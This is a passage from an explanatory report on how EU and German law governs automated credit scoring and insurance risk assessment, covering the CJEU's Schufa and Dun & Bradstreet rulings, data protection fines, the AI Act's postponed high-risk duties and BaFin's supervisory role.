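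vzbv rejected the premise of the question. The GDPR already requires every firm to collect no more data than it needs, so supervisors should enforce this for all products instead of creating a special category. Some industry respondents shared the concern that a separate category might suggest the principle did not apply elsewhere. vzbv also considered full data sovereignty wishful thinking, and wanted the law to protect people who do not manage their data carefully. That seems the more realistic starting point, given how few people read the terms they accept.

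The principle of collecting only necessary data leaves room for dispute, because almost any detail might improve a risk estimate slightly. In his 2019 interview, Hufeld asked at what point a marginal improvement in risk assessment justifies collecting more data. He said firms on the German market were not yet collecting virtually everything on these grounds, but he wanted society to decide on red lines.

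A 2023 EU directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, bars lenders from using social networks as a source when they assess creditworthiness for consumer credit. BaFin had said that customers might one day have to open up data such as their social media accounts to get better terms. There is no equally specific ban for insurance.

### What the law now requires

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice closed part of the gap that vzbv saw in outsourced scores. The case concerned Schufa, Germany's largest credit bureau, which calculates scores but leaves the lending decision to banks. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the bank draws strongly on the score. The GDPR prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, such as the customer's explicit consent, and the customer is then entitled to safeguards such as human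 intervention.

A second judgment, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company used their data to reach the result. Providing only a formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims a trade secret has to submit the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. vzbv had proposed confidential reviews of this kind in 2018.

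A right to an explanation is of little use to consumers who can't assess the explanation. In *Institutionalizing explainability*, Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) suggest treating explanations as a public good and creating an intermediary between consumers and scoring companies. The intermediary could in principle compare many cases, which a single customer who has been refused cannot do.

In 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank 300,000 euros for refusing to give a customer specific reasons for automatically rejecting his credit card application despite his high income and good Schufa score. Hamburg's authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros in 2025 for similarly failing to explain automated refusals. Both cases confirm that automated systems have turned away creditworthy people in Germany, but they involve individuals. They are not evidence that whole groups have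 lost access, which was BaFin's main concern as a supervisor.

The AI Act classifies AI that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except where firms use it to detect fraud. AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance is also high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, document the system and allow for human oversight. Banks and insurers must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use these systems, and people can demand an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them.

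Car and home insurance are not on this list, so the Act's high-risk duties do not cover the behaviour-based car policies that vzbv worried about. The Act also gives nobody a right to a loan or a policy, and does not ban firms from basing prices on what customers are willing to pay.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them in amendments to which the Council gave final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). For credit scoring and for life and health insurance, they will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Lawmakers delayed the duties partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that firms can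 use to show compliance.

BaFin's role is clearer. It gained new powers in July 2026 with a new law, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Finanzaufsicht*. The Bundestag had scheduled a vote on the German implementing law for 11 June, according to *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Hausding, 2026). The AI Act generally assigns oversight of high-risk systems in regulated financial services to the financial supervisor. BaFin can therefore examine how a bank uses a credit score, but a company that only calculates scores may fall outside its remit. Data protection authorities remain responsible for enforcing the rights the court confirmed in the two judgments.
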